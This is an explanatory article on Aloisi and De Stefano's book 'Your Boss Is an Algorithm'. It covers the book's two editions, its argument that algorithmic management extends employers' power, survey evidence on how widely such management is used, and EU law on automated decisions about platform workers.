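# "Your Boss Is an Algorithm" by Antonio Aloisi and Valerio De Stefano

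## The book, its authors and its two editions

*Your Boss Is an Algorithm* is a book by the labour lawyers Antonio Aloisi and Valerio De Stefano about work in which software takes over some of what managers do. The Italian publisher Laterza released the original, *Il tuo capo è un algoritmo*, in October 2020, and Hart Publishing, an imprint of Bloomsbury, published an English edition in 2022. According to the English publisher's summary, digital tools are more likely to replace managers and intensify the organisation of work than to cause mass unemployment. The authors' main remedies are labour law and collective bargaining, the negotiation of working conditions between employers and trade unions.

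### The authors and their readers

Aloisi and De Stefano both studied law at Bocconi University in Milan and earned their doctorates there, De Stefano in 2011 and Aloisi in 2018. De Stefano stayed on as a postdoctoral researcher while working part-time for an international law firm. From 2014 to 2017 he was an officer of the International Labour Organization in Geneva, the United Nations agency that sets labour standards. He then became research professor of labour law at KU Leuven in Belgium and held that post when the Italian edition came out.

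Valerio De Stefano moved to Osgoode Hall Law School, part of York University in Toronto, in January 2022, according to the school's profile *De Stefano, Valerio*. The biographical note to *Your Boss Is an Algorithm* lists him as a tenured associate professor there. He is now a full professor and holds the Canada Research Chair in Innovation, Law and Society. Two journal issues he edited before the book suggest its origins. The first, in 2016, was on crowdsourcing and the gig economy, and the second, in 2019, was on automation, artificial intelligence and labour protection.

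Aloisi trained at the Milan office of the law firm Freshfields, spent two years in the cabinet office of the Italian education ministry, and held a postdoctoral fellowship in Florence. According to IE University's profile *Antonio Aloisi*, he has worked in Madrid since 2019, as an assistant professor until 2024 and an associate professor since, so he held the same teaching post when both editions came out. Between 2020 and 2022 he also held a Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowship, a European Union research grant, for a project called "Boss Ex Machina". The project aimed to map how employers use automated decisions and to assess whether existing law can deal with them adequately, which is close to the subject of the book.

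Aloisi and De Stefano still write together. On 30 November 2026, the website Social Europe published their article *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, which contributes to the European debate over new legislation on the book's subject.

Aloisi and De Stefano wrote the book for general readers as well as lawyers. De Stefano told his university, York, in *Technology and work* that they had deliberately made it accessible to the average reader: "We want everyone to understand the issues at stake". He said regulators, unions, scholars and the wider public would have to deal with those issues. Booksellers' data for the English hardback, however, list the target group as higher education. The pun-filled chapter headings fit De Stefano's description better, and reviewers have also remarked on the accessible style.

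### Four terms

The book's argument depends on four terms. Two of them, managerial prerogative and employment status, come from labour law and are much older than the software.

**Managerial prerogative** is an employer's legal authority to direct, monitor and discipline its workers. A supermarket manager uses it to move a cashier from the tills to the stockroom for the afternoon, check that she has gone, and give her a written warning if she refuses. A customer who hires a self-employed plumber can complain about the work or decline to pay for it, but has no such authority over the plumber.

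**Employment status** is the legal classification of a worker as employed or self-employed, and it determines which labour rights apply. A courier whose contract describes her as self-employed will normally have no right to paid holiday unless a court finds that she is really an employee. Courts and inspectors therefore cannot rely on the contract alone. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which lawyers usually call the Platform Work Directive, gives more weight to how the person actually works than to the label the parties chose.

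**Platform work** is paid work that a company assigns through an app or website. Some of it is done in person, such as takeaway delivery and cleaning, and some entirely online. The directive, which came two years after the English edition, gives a more exact definition. A "digital labour platform" must provide its service at least partly by electronic means and at a customer's request. It must organise work that individuals do for payment, as a necessary part of the service, and it must use automated systems to monitor them or make decisions about them. The definition excludes services whose main purpose is to share assets or to let private individuals resell goods, so a website for letting a spare room does not count.

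**Algorithmic management** is the use of software to do some or all of a manager's tasks, such as hiring, assigning work, monitoring, rating, disciplining and dismissing. For example, a restaurant chain might use a program that drafts next week's rota from a sales forecast and sends the shifts to the staff's phones. The OECD points out that such tools do not necessarily use artificial intelligence. In an interview about the Italian edition, De Stefano told the website Morning Future that what people call an algorithm at work is very often a rudimentary application.

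The practice also extends beyond platforms. The restaurant's waiters may have ordinary employment contracts. In the same interview, Aloisi said that platform workers made up between 1% and 4% of Europe's working population, and that the problems typical of platform work were spreading to all sectors. This is why the book also has sections on factories, recruitment and home working, although its subtitle refers to "platform work".

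In ordinary employment, the employer may give orders, and in return the worker has the rights of an employee. In the Morning Future interview, Aloisi complained that platforms use algorithms to organise and control the work but withhold those rights by treating the workers as self-employed in their contracts. He described the result as "extreme subordination" under the appearance of autonomy.

### Monitoring and managing

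Algorithmic management is easily confused with plain electronic monitoring, partly because the same equipment can serve for both. Killoran and Park (2025), in *Algorithmic Bosses, Labor Exploitation, and Dignity Erosion*, a review of the book, mention HubStaff and Sneek, which track remote staff through their keystrokes or webcams. If such a program logs an employee's keystrokes and a supervisor reads the log, the software only records the work, and the supervisor decides whether to give any praise or warning. If the program also turns the same log into a score and gives fewer shifts to people with low scores, it is doing part of the supervisor's job.

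European law makes a similar but not identical distinction. The European Union's directive separately defines "automated monitoring systems", which monitor, supervise or evaluate work electronically, and "automated decision-making systems", which take or support decisions that significantly affect workers, such as those on recruitment, assignments, earnings, working time, promotion or account suspension.

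The directive treats evaluation as part of monitoring, so a program that scores workers is a monitoring system even if the scores have no further consequence. A program that only supports a decision counts as a decision-making system, so the directive still applies to software that ranks candidates when a manager signs off the list.

The OECD uses a broader definition than either. It counts the collection of data about workers as algorithmic management even when no software processes the data. Its list of fifteen uses includes allocating schedules, tracking location and work speed, and sanctioning poor performance. A firm that only tracks the location of its vans would therefore count as an adopter in the OECD's employer survey, while under the narrower distinction it would only be monitoring its drivers. The OECD itself attributes its high adoption figures to this broad definition, which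 matters when comparing them with figures from other sources.

### From the Italian edition to the English

Laterza published the Italian edition, *Il tuo capo è un algoritmo*, in its series "Tempi nuovi" (ISBN 9788858141298), and the catalogue entry lists xvi and 223 pages. Hart published the English edition online on 30 May 2022, according to the European University Institute's record of *Your Boss Is an Algorithm* (2022), and in print on 14 July (paperback ISBN 9781509953189). Booksellers list 200 pages for the paperback and 240 for the hardback, while Killoran and Park give 190.

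Both editions have an introduction, three chapters and a conclusion. The first chapter discusses predictions of a future without work and ends with the "human in command" principle, which holds that people should keep control of machines at work and stay legally accountable for decisions about workers. The second chapter covers how work is changing. One part, on technology at the service of work, has sections on factory robots, home working and online recruitment, while another, on work at the service of technology, covers the measurement of staff and the algorithmic boss. De Stefano used the same contrast when he spoke to York University about technologies that "put the human at the service of the tech".

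The last chapter covers rights and platform work, from the vocabulary of "sharing" to whether labour law is obsolete. The conclusion, "A Job Well Done", is about the future of labour law, with sections on universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work) and negotiating the algorithm.

In the Italian edition, the chapter on the end of work takes up only 17 pages, while the chapters on changing work and on rights take up 74 and 75, and the conclusion 30. Aloisi and De Stefano evidently wanted to deal with mass unemployment quickly and get on to the jobs that remain.

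Every section of the Italian edition has a counterpart in the same position in the English one, and many headings are nearly literal translations. The table shows the more noticeable differences.

| Subject | Italian edition, 2020 (translated) | English edition, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Subtitle | Against inhuman work | Artificial Intelligence, Platform Work and Labour |
| The end of work | Don't panic, the rumours of the end of work are false | A Future Without Work? Raining on the 'Full Automation' Parade |
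| Home working | "Smart working", living over the shop. Out of hours and out of place? | Remote Work, Out of Sight and Out of Place? Beyond the Pandemic Panopticon |
| Software as boss | Toe the line, your boss is an algorithm | Working under the Algorithmic Boss |
| European policy | Brussels–Rome: delivery successfully completed | The European Way: Strengthening the Social Dimension Step by Step |
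| Flexibility | Against the deception of a choice between protections and flexibility | Regulation, Flexibility and the 'Spirit' of Innovation |
| Universal protection | Towards a universal model of protections for modern times | Moving Towards a Universal Model of Protection for Modern Times? |

Some of this is to be expected when a book changes language, since few English readers would recognise "smart working", the usual Italian expression for flexible or remote work. The new heading also adds the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one unseen guard could watch any inmate. The pandemic was already a concern when the Italian edition came out, during the first year of COVID-19. Discussing that edition with Morning Future, De Stefano said that working from home in the pandemic was the opposite of smart working because people were forced to do it, and he pointed out that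 makers of monitoring software had profited from it.

The Brussels–Rome heading jokingly imitates a courier company's text message and pairs Italy's capital with the European Union's. The English heading names neither city and describes a gradual process. The difference may only reflect the audience. According to the publisher's summary, the English edition offers examples from the EU, the UK and the US, so a heading about Rome would have seemed odd to its readers.

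In the Italian edition, the heading of the section on flexibility calls it a deception to make people choose between protecting workers and allowing firms flexibility. In the English edition, the heading only names the topics, with a hint of irony in the quotation marks around "spirit". This doesn't necessarily mean the authors softened their view, since the English summary still raises the same issue by asking whether flexibility and protection can be reconciled.

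Some headings also differ in their question marks. The heading about the postponement of the "robocalypse" has a question mark only in Italian, while the one about a universal model of protection has a question mark only in English. The English headings are not consistently more cautious than the Italian ones, so these differences may not mean anything.

The most visible change is to the subtitle. The Italian one, "Contro il lavoro disumano" ("Against inhuman work"), is polemical, while the English one lists the book's subjects. The publishers' summaries, both reproduced on Aloisi's website, also differ. The Italian summary begins with fears of unemployment and surveillance, then says that there are no good or bad technologies, only distorted and conscious uses of them. The corresponding line in the English summary says that technology is never neutral.

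The Morning Future interview contains both statements, so they need not reflect a change of mind. Aloisi and De Stefano think a tool is neither good nor bad in itself, but not neutral either, because people decide how to design and use it. The prediction that software will replace managers sooner than it causes mass unemployment appears only in the English summary, but the Italian table of contents already had a section on the algorithmic boss and another that dismissed the end of work as a rumour.

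## The argument that algorithms extend employers' power

Aloisi and De Stefano's thesis is that software at work adds to the authority employers already have. They have also argued for it outside the book. De Stefano (2020), in *Algorithmic Bosses and How to Tame Them*, made the legal case in the year the Italian edition came out, and in 2021 the two wrote a shorter article for IE University, *Introducing the Algorithmic Boss*. In these pieces and the Morning Future interview, the argument has five premises:

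1. The debate about automation has counted the jobs that may disappear and neglected the quality of those that remain.
2. Software already does many of the tasks of managers.
3. The law gives employers authority over workers, and the limits on that authority date from a time when people supervised in person. Software therefore enlarges the power without enlarging the limits.
4. Practices that companies tried on platform workers are spreading to warehouses and offices.
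5. None of this is inevitable.

In a 2013 paper, the Oxford scholars Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of computerisation. De Stefano complains that researchers then argued mostly about the number. Many seemed to assume that machines would take over the dull and dangerous tasks and that people who kept their jobs would find them rewarding. On that view, governments would only need to retrain workers and support those who could not find a place. But counting jobs doesn't show how the work itself may change, as when a worker keeps her job but a scanner now times her every movement.

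De Stefano regards algorithmic management as a form of automation that affects middle managers. A delivery platform that asks customers to rate couriers, for example, hands performance assessment to the customers and uses software to process their answers. One of his examples from office work is Crossover's WorkSmart, which combined keyboard activity, screenshots and webcam photos into a "timecard" every ten minutes.

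The argument depends mainly on its premise about the law. An employment contract gives the employer control over the work, and De Stefano quotes American scholars who conclude that workers have no protection against surveillance as such unless regulation specifically provides it. In the past, the physical limits of supervision gave workers some protection. A foreman could watch only a few people at a time, and he forgot much of what he saw. Software removes those limits even if the employer's legal rights stay the same. Aloisi and De Stefano called the result a "genetic mutation" of employers' authority, without a matching increase in the usual counterweights. De Stefano discusses European rules on privacy and data protection at length, but considers them insufficient.

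In the Morning Future interview, Aloisi called platform work a test-bed for other sectors. The apps in De Stefano's essay that process diners' opinions of individual waiters fit that description. But another of his examples predates the first ride-hailing apps, so employers did not get all of these ideas from platforms. In 2008 a company called Cataphora marketed a system that searched corporate emails for "idea generators", and when the recession came, personnel managers began layoffs with people who had scored poorly.

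The last premise replies to what De Stefano calls techno-determinism, the belief that technology follows its own course and regulation can only get in the way. He points out that many countries already regulate mass redundancies, usually by requiring firms to consult workers' representatives first. He adds that nobody has proved that these laws harm the economy, and that strong worker involvement goes together with high productivity. The causation could run the other way, since prosperous firms may find it easier to consult, but the existence of these laws is enough to show that regulation is possible.

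### Obedient workers, superfluous managers

In the 2021 article, Aloisi and De Stefano wrote that advanced technologies are "making workers obedient and managers superfluous". Without managers, workers would still have an employer to obey, because managerial prerogative belongs to the employer, usually a company, and managers only exercise it on the company's behalf.

Suppose a parcel company replaces fifteen of its twenty supervisors with software that assigns routes and flags late deliveries. The drivers still answer to the company. It now has more power over them because it can check every delivery instead of a sample, while paying fifteen fewer salaries.

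The fifteen supervisors were also employees, and they have lost their jobs. Aloisi and De Stefano introduce the remark by saying that technology is not making humans redundant, but this can only be true of the workforce as a whole. De Stefano's essay warns that monitoring software could displace personnel staff.

Some evidence also suggests that managers' jobs are changing rather than disappearing. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. Of these, 60% reported a greater need for analytical skills and 32% a greater need for social skills such as empathy and resolving conflicts. Managers who used algorithmic management tools also tended to report more autonomy in their decisions. These answers suggest that managers are still needed, although the OECD could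 only question those who still had jobs.

### Amazon's warehouses and a shop's rota

De Stefano's clearest example is the Amazon warehouse. Amazon stores its goods apparently at random, so a worker cannot learn where items are. A device guides her to each item in turn, and in effect she receives a new order each time. The same system records how quickly she works, so Amazon can measure every individual without anyone watching. If her figures fall short, she may receive an automatic warning or even lose her job "without input from supervisors", a phrase De Stefano quotes.

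A single system directs, monitors and disciplines workers, and so exercises all three parts of managerial prerogative. In an older warehouse, a supervisor would have had to notice that a worker was slow and decide whether it mattered, and he might have known that she had hurt her back.

Researchers studying warehouses describe a larger role for people. According to the research review *Algorithmic Management*, human managers there still encourage and discipline workers when an algorithm prompts them to. The review also cites a 2018 study by Briken and Taylor, who found that managers at Amazon carry out decisions based on data analytics. These findings count against the idea that managers are superfluous, but they do much less to weaken the claim that algorithms extend employers' power, because a warning prompted by an algorithm is just as severe when a manager delivers it.

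A scheduling program that a manager can override is a harder case, because the manager still makes the final decision. Suppose a clothing shop's program forecasts a quiet Thursday and drafts a rota with three sales assistants instead of five. The manager knows that the school holidays start that day, so she keeps all five.

Most algorithmic management outside platforms is of this kind. *Algorithmic Management* sets out a scale on which "conditional" systems rely on managers to step in when asked, "high" systems do not need them, and "full" systems prevent them from intervening. Scheduling tools usually depend on managers' input, while ride-hailing platforms are rare examples of the "high" level.

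Whether a manager can make good use of the override depends on her circumstances. She may be too busy to check the forecast, or head office may penalise her for exceeding the staffing budget. She may also not understand the forecast. In the OECD survey, 27% of managers who used algorithmic tools reported difficulty following the tools' logic, and 28% said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision.

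A manager who is free to change the rota may still not protect staff from its effects. De Stefano notes that employers use scheduling programs to match shifts to expected demand, which makes hours and incomes unstable. Employers always had the authority to rewrite the rota, but doing so by hand every few days would have taken far more work. The scheduling tool therefore only partly supports the claim that software does managers' jobs, and better supports the claim that it extends an existing power.

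### Bias, safety and productivity

De Stefano accepts that monitoring can serve genuine needs, including those of workers. If something goes wrong, for instance, an accurate record may prove that an employee did her job properly. But he disagrees with the more optimistic claims about bias, safety and productivity.

Supporters of algorithmic management argue that consistent metrics would remove supervisors' favouritism and prejudice. De Stefano replies that a program built on a company's past hiring decisions may repeat any prejudice in them. Removing gender and race from the data might not help, because career breaks can identify women, and names or postcodes can identify minorities. People may also trust the result more because a machine produced it.

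This shows that software can discriminate, but not that it discriminates more than the supervisors it replaces. Aloisi and De Stefano conceded in 2021 that examining automated decisions could, in theory, expose human flaws. Managers in the United States commonly told the OECD that the tools reduced bias, while those in Europe and Japan were more likely to say they had no effect or increased it. The OECD collected these managers' opinions but did not compare the decisions themselves.

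De Stefano agrees that wearable devices can help to prevent accidents and detect stress, but he objects that they can also become a means of endless surveillance, which itself causes stress. Employers may also learn very private things from health data. He gives the example of medical insurance claims that suggest an employee intends to become pregnant. The case for a safety device therefore depends a good deal on who sees the data and whether the employer may use it for anything else.

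The argument about productivity is the least settled. De Stefano cites research on retail workers that found scheduling algorithms produced poor results because they ignored the hidden costs of unstable shifts, and Aloisi told Morning Future that strict control ends up reducing productivity. However, 60% of the managers in the OECD survey said that the tools improved their decisions, mainly by providing more information and letting them decide faster. The survey recorded managers' opinions of their own decisions rather than measuring output, and the retail research cannot establish whether the same effects occur in warehouses.

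If close monitoring reliably reduced productivity, firms would have good reason to give it up without new laws. Aloisi and De Stefano's argument for regulation is stronger if employers don't notice the lost productivity, or if monitoring harms the workers instead of the firm.

### How far algorithmic management has spread

In the OECD's survey of managers, 90% in the United States said their firms had at least one of its fifteen kinds of tool, compared with an average of 79% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan. In Europe, 69% of firms had tools that instruct workers and 67% had tools that monitor them, but only 35% had tools that evaluate them. Across all six countries, 14% of firms used software to sanction poor performance, so automatic warnings like those De Stefano describes at Amazon are unusual.

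The European Commission's Joint Research Centre surveyed workers instead of managers. It interviewed 70,316 people by telephone in all 27 EU countries in late 2024 and early 2025, and Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe*. Aloisi was among the academics who commented on the questionnaire and the report. The interviewers asked whether automatic systems, with little or no human input, did things managers typically do. The table gives the results for employees.

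| What the automatic system does | Share of EU employees |
|---|---|
| Allocates shifts or working hours | 24% |
| Allocates tasks | 21% |
| Awards points, prizes or stars | 13% |
| Ranks workers against their colleagues | 12% |
| Gives instructions | 10% |
| Can cancel shifts after low ratings | 7% |
| Sets the speed of work | 5% |
| Uses customer ratings to allocate work | 4% |

These shares are far lower than the OECD's, partly because the OECD uses a broad definition and partly because it counts firms. A firm with a thousand employees counts as an adopter even if it uses one tool for ten of them. A worker who receives her shifts on her phone may not know whether a manager approved them, so the 24% may include rotas like the one in the clothing shop. Both surveys support the claim that software now does managers' tasks, but more for planning work than for judging or punishing workers.

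The claim that practices have spread from platforms is harder to test, because a single survey cannot show where a practice began. In 2022, when the Joint Research Centre ran a smaller pilot survey in Germany and Spain, software allocated the working hours of just over 10% of German workers and almost 20% of Spanish ones. In the later survey, the figures were 23% and 32%. The pilot was exploratory, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

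Employees who use only mobile devices at work reported the most algorithmic management, and Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues say this resembles how platforms manage couriers and other workers on the move. But only 4% of employees have work allocated using customer ratings, perhaps the most characteristic platform practice.

Monitoring is also much less intense in ordinary jobs. Three-quarters of the online platform workers surveyed for Eurofound's *Algorithmic control* reported constant time tracking, and half reported surveillance of their screens. Among EU employees generally, 37% said their employers digitally monitored their hours, and 11% their computer use. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues classify about 2% of workers (still three or four million people) as fully "platformised", meaning that their location and computer activity are both monitored and their work is directed and evaluated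 automatically.

This 2% reported less autonomy than the average worker and about a fifth of a standard deviation more stress. Office workers whose employers combined computer monitoring with automatic evaluation had average or better conditions. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues do not claim that the software caused any of these differences, and some of the jobs may have been stressful before employers introduced it.

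*Job quality and the platformisation of regular work* (2026), a later paper from the same survey, linked platformisation to poorer job quality almost exclusively in Central and Eastern Europe. Workers in western countries generally fared no worse. Its authors think labour market institutions explain the contrast. That would support Aloisi and De Stefano's view that the harm is not inevitable, although a comparison between countries cannot rule out other explanations.

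### Has mass unemployment arrived?

In its summary of the English edition, the publisher predicted that software would replace managers sooner than it caused mass unemployment. That edition came out six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Anyone who checks the prediction against employment data since then is therefore checking it for a much more capable technology than employers were using at the time.

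Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the American payroll company ADP that cover between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, up to June 2026. They grouped occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could affect, and compared employment with its level in November 2022. Employment had grown by about 6% in the whole sample and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. They found no evidence of job displacement across the economy.

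Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse. Their employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and rose by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Employment in the more exposed group was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed group, compared with 15% lower a year earlier. The gap came mainly from reduced hiring, and there was no comparable gap among experienced workers.

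Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that the figures do not establish that AI is the cause. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of the trends began before ChatGPT. Iscenko and Millet (2026) had already called the AI diagnosis flawed in response to an earlier version of the paper. Two findings support the AI explanation. The losses are greatest in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. The sample also includes only firms that were present throughout, which matters for the prediction about mass unemployment because surviving firms tend to grow faster than the rest.

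The evidence from France is less detailed. In June, the French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concluded that studies could not yet determine AI's total effect, partly because firms' adoption was still modest, though certain trends could be linked to AI. Genre and Parpais of the Banque de France surveyed some 7,000 firms early in 2026 and found that they expected AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years.

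A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to firms hiring fewer people rather than to layoffs.

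The 1.5 million figure is the gap from a projection, so it depends on how long the earlier trend would have lasted, and the report presents AI only as a possible cause. RAISE US also has a stake in the subject, since it is a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI and its partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic, as Boak reported in *AI is plowing through the workplace* (2026).

So far the prediction has held for employment as a whole, but less well for white-collar work. These figures don't show whether software has replaced managers, the other half of the prediction. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no gap among experienced workers, which gives no sign that managers have been replaced, but they measured exposure to language models, not to software that manages people.

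The fall in hiring also exposes a gap in the argument. Aloisi and De Stefano contrast the number of jobs with the quality of those that remain, and they are mainly concerned with people who already have an employer. Graduates whom no firm hires have neither lost a job nor been managed by an algorithm. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), from the US Census Bureau, suggests that this group has suffered. Among new graduates with the most AI-exposed degrees, initial employment fell by five percentage points and earnings fell by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors.

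## The legal proposals and what the law has done since

Aloisi and De Stefano want to limit what employers may do with software, mostly by extending existing laws. De Stefano's 2020 essay and the pair's 2021 article explain the reasoning behind their proposals.

Suppose a rider delivers meals for an app under a contract that describes her as self-employed. One evening she cannot log in. The platform's software has closed her account, without anyone at the company looking at her case, because her average customer rating fell below 4.5. Her rating fell after a week in which the app sent her on long trips and the food arrived cold.

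Nearly a third of the platform workers Human Rights Watch surveyed in Texas said an algorithm had deactivated their accounts at least once, according to Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*. Nearly half of those workers were later cleared of wrongdoing.

### The proposals

The rider's first problem is her employment status, which normally leaves her without sick pay, the minimum wage or protection from unfair dismissal. Aloisi and De Stefano want protection to depend less on that status. In their article for IE University, they welcomed a Spanish plan to tell everyone who works through a platform about the logic of the algorithms that affect their working conditions.

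De Stefano treats labour rights as human rights, because the law gives employers authority over other people and human rights exist partly to limit authority. By that reasoning, a company that directs a self-employed rider through an app should face similar limits. The argument works best for rights such as privacy, safety and equal treatment. Paid holiday is harder to detach from employment, since somebody must decide which company pays for it when a rider has three apps open at once.

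The phrase "human in command" comes from a 2017 opinion of the European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU's institutions. De Stefano proposes turning it into a legal rule that a person must review any managerial decision software suggests and remain legally accountable for it, together with the company. The rule would also cover the criteria behind those decisions. If a self-learning program began to give more weight to speed, a manager would have to approve the change, tell the workers and negotiate over it. In the rider's case, someone would have had to read the complaints about cold food before closing the account, and could not have blamed the system afterwards.

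A reviewer with hundreds of closures to approve in a day may simply approve them all. To guard against this, De Stefano asks in a footnote on data protection law for standards that stop companies from using human reviewers as a formality.

De Stefano argues for negotiating the algorithm because he thinks individuals cannot cope with this technology alone. A rider can dispute her own rating, but she cannot find out whether the app sends everyone in her district on long trips. A union can find out by comparing many riders' records. De Stefano suggests that collective agreements could regulate the data companies collect and the software that directs and disciplines workers. They could also create independent bodies to own some of the data. Legislation would provide the default rules, but he thinks agreements can adapt to new technology more quickly.

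The remaining proposal is to use discrimination and workplace safety law alongside data protection. Aloisi and De Stefano wrote in 2021 that without them, privacy law is "a blunt weapon", partly because companies can reuse data for new purposes. They would apply safety law to software that sets the pace of work, and discrimination law to software that distributes jobs, rewards or promotions.

The rider might therefore have a discrimination claim if customers gave lower ratings to riders with foreign names, and a safety claim if she had to ride dangerously to keep her score. A court in Bologna applied discrimination law in 2020. As Simet and Bacciarelli recount, it found that Deliveroo's system unlawfully reduced riders' access to shifts after they missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike.

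### Why basic income would not be enough

Many technology entrepreneurs have proposed a universal basic income as the answer to unemployment caused by automation. De Stefano notes that some labour advocates support the idea too, and he does not oppose it, but he objects to the claim that it would make employment law unnecessary. Those who make this claim argue that workers with a secure income could hold out for better wages and would no longer need the law to make up for their weak bargaining position.

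De Stefano replies that this confuses protection "on the market" with protection "on the job". Workers need money when they have no job or a poor one, but employment law also limits what employers may do to workers throughout their employment. Its rules on discrimination, working hours and privacy restrain powers that the law itself gives to employers.

A basic income would help the rider pay her rent after the closure, but it would not entitle her to a reason for the closure, correct a mistaken rating or stop the platform from tracking her.

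Supporters of basic income could argue that it would let riders leave more easily, so platforms would have to treat them better to keep them. That might reduce abuses riders can see, provided other companies behave differently. It is less likely to work against a scoring system that riders don't know about, or one that every delivery app in the city uses.

### The closed account under the GDPR

The rider already has some rights under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, whatever her employment status. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Losing access to paid work is a significant effect, and nobody at the platform took part in the decision.

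But Article 22 makes an exception for fully automated decisions that are necessary for entering into or performing a contract, and De Stefano expected many decisions about work to qualify. If the platform relied on this exception, it would have to let the rider give her side of the story, contest the closure and ask for a person to intervene.

The rider could use all her rights under Article 22 and still have no account. An employee might read her objection, check that her rating is 4.4 and confirm the closure. To win, she would need to show that the platform had broken a rule, such as a ban on counting complaints caused by its own choice of routes. For this reason De Stefano, borrowing a phrase from data protection scholars, warns that Article 22 could remain "an empty shell".

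EU countries can fill this gap under Article 88, which lets them adopt more specific rules on employees' data, either by law or through collective agreements. An agreement could tell the platform to ignore ratings from unusually long trips, require two warnings before closing an account, and send disputes to a panel that the union and the company appoint together. The rider would then have a standard to invoke. However, Article 88 does not require countries to adopt such rules. It also concerns employees' data, so she might first have to prove that she is an employee.

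A recent case suggests that Article 22 has more force than De Stefano feared. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions about its drivers. The French regulator, CNIL, cooperated in the case. According to its notice *Automated decisions* (2026), Uber's system had suspended drivers for suspected fraud and suspended or permanently removed them for low ratings. The Dutch authority found that no human had been involved in these decisions.

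The case began in 2020, when a French human rights association complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers, and it took six years to reach a decision. Uber told Reuters that it would appeal and that its policies include human reviews, as Sterling reported in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The finding also concerns the absence of a human rather than the fairness of the ratings. A platform could therefore respond by hiring reviewers who apply the same threshold, which wouldn't solve De Stefano's problem.

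### The closed account under the Platform Work Directive

The European Union's 2024 directive covers both the rider's status and the closure. If she asks a court to recognise her as an employee, she must point to facts that indicate direction and control. Relevant facts include the platform's use of automated systems. The court must then presume she is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise.

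National law still determines what counts as control, so riders for the same app could be employees in one country and self-employed in another. The presumption does not cover tax, criminal or social security proceedings unless a country extends it to them. For contracts already running on 2 December 2026, it applies only to the period from that date.

The rules on closing her account apply whatever the outcome of that case. By the rider's first working day, the platform must tell her the grounds on which it closes accounts, the main factors its software uses and their relative importance. A person must make any decision to suspend or close an account, with no exception for decisions necessary to a contract. Platforms must also employ enough people to oversee their systems, give them authority to override automated decisions, and not punish them for using it.

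The platform must give the rider written reasons for the closure by the day it takes effect. If she requests a review, the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. If the closure infringed her rights, the platform must reverse it or, where that is impossible, compensate her. These rules on reasons and review don't cover people who count as "business users" under a separate EU regulation, so they may exclude some of the self-employed.

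The directive entitles the rider to a human decision and an explanation, but it does not list acceptable reasons for closing an account. Her case therefore still depends largely on her employment status. If the court finds that she is an employee, national dismissal law can provide a standard for judging the platform's reason. If she remains self-employed, she may have little more than her contract to rely on.

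It also determines who is covered by the directive's safety rules. Platforms must assess whether their systems could cause accidents or stress, and must not use them to put undue pressure on workers, but these duties cover only employees. Some other protections apply to everyone. Platforms may not process data on a rider's emotional state or private conversations, collect data while she is off duty, or use data to predict whether she will join a union. At least every two years, they must evaluate how automated decisions affect people, including their equal treatment.

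The directive gives workers stronger collective rights than the GDPR does. Platforms must consult workers' representatives before introducing or substantially changing automated systems. The representatives may bring in an expert, and the platform must pay for one if it has more than 250 workers in the country. Platforms must also give riders a private channel for contacting one another and their representatives.

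Article 28 of the Platform Work Directive allows collective agreements to add more specific rules on the data of everyone who performs platform work, whereas Article 88 of the GDPR covers only employees. But a platform that has consulted the union may still go ahead without its consent. Governments must encourage collective bargaining, but De Stefano wanted the criteria themselves to be subject to negotiation.

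The directive's most obvious gap is that it covers only people who work for platforms. A warehouse worker who loses her job through the same kind of software gets none of these rights, although Aloisi and De Stefano's main concern was that such practices were spreading to ordinary employers.

The directive resembles Aloisi and De Stefano's proposals in many respects, but this is not evidence that the book influenced it. The European Economic and Social Committee had already called for human command in 2017, and the European Commission was consulting on platform work by the time the two wrote their 2021 article.

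### Which countries met the deadline

A directive binds governments, which must transpose it, or write it into national law. Until they do, a rider generally cannot rely on it directly against a private company. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* that only four of the 27 EU countries met the deadline of 2 December 2026.

The four countries that met the deadline were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, according to Haász's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had carried out parts of the directive, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws that gave platform workers employment status. About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. Simet and Bacciarelli, writing the day before the deadline, did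 not yet count Lithuania among the countries that had complied, and listed Germany and Denmark among eight countries without a published draft.

If the rider works in Germany, subcontracting may also be a problem for her. Some delivery platforms hire their riders through other companies, so her employer could be a firm that does not control the app. The directive requires countries to give riders who work through intermediaries the same protection as those hired directly, but lets governments choose how.

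The German government was considering whether to make platforms employ their workers directly, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026). Bronowicka and Kocher (2026), in *Employees without Employers*, support a ban on subcontracting in food delivery.

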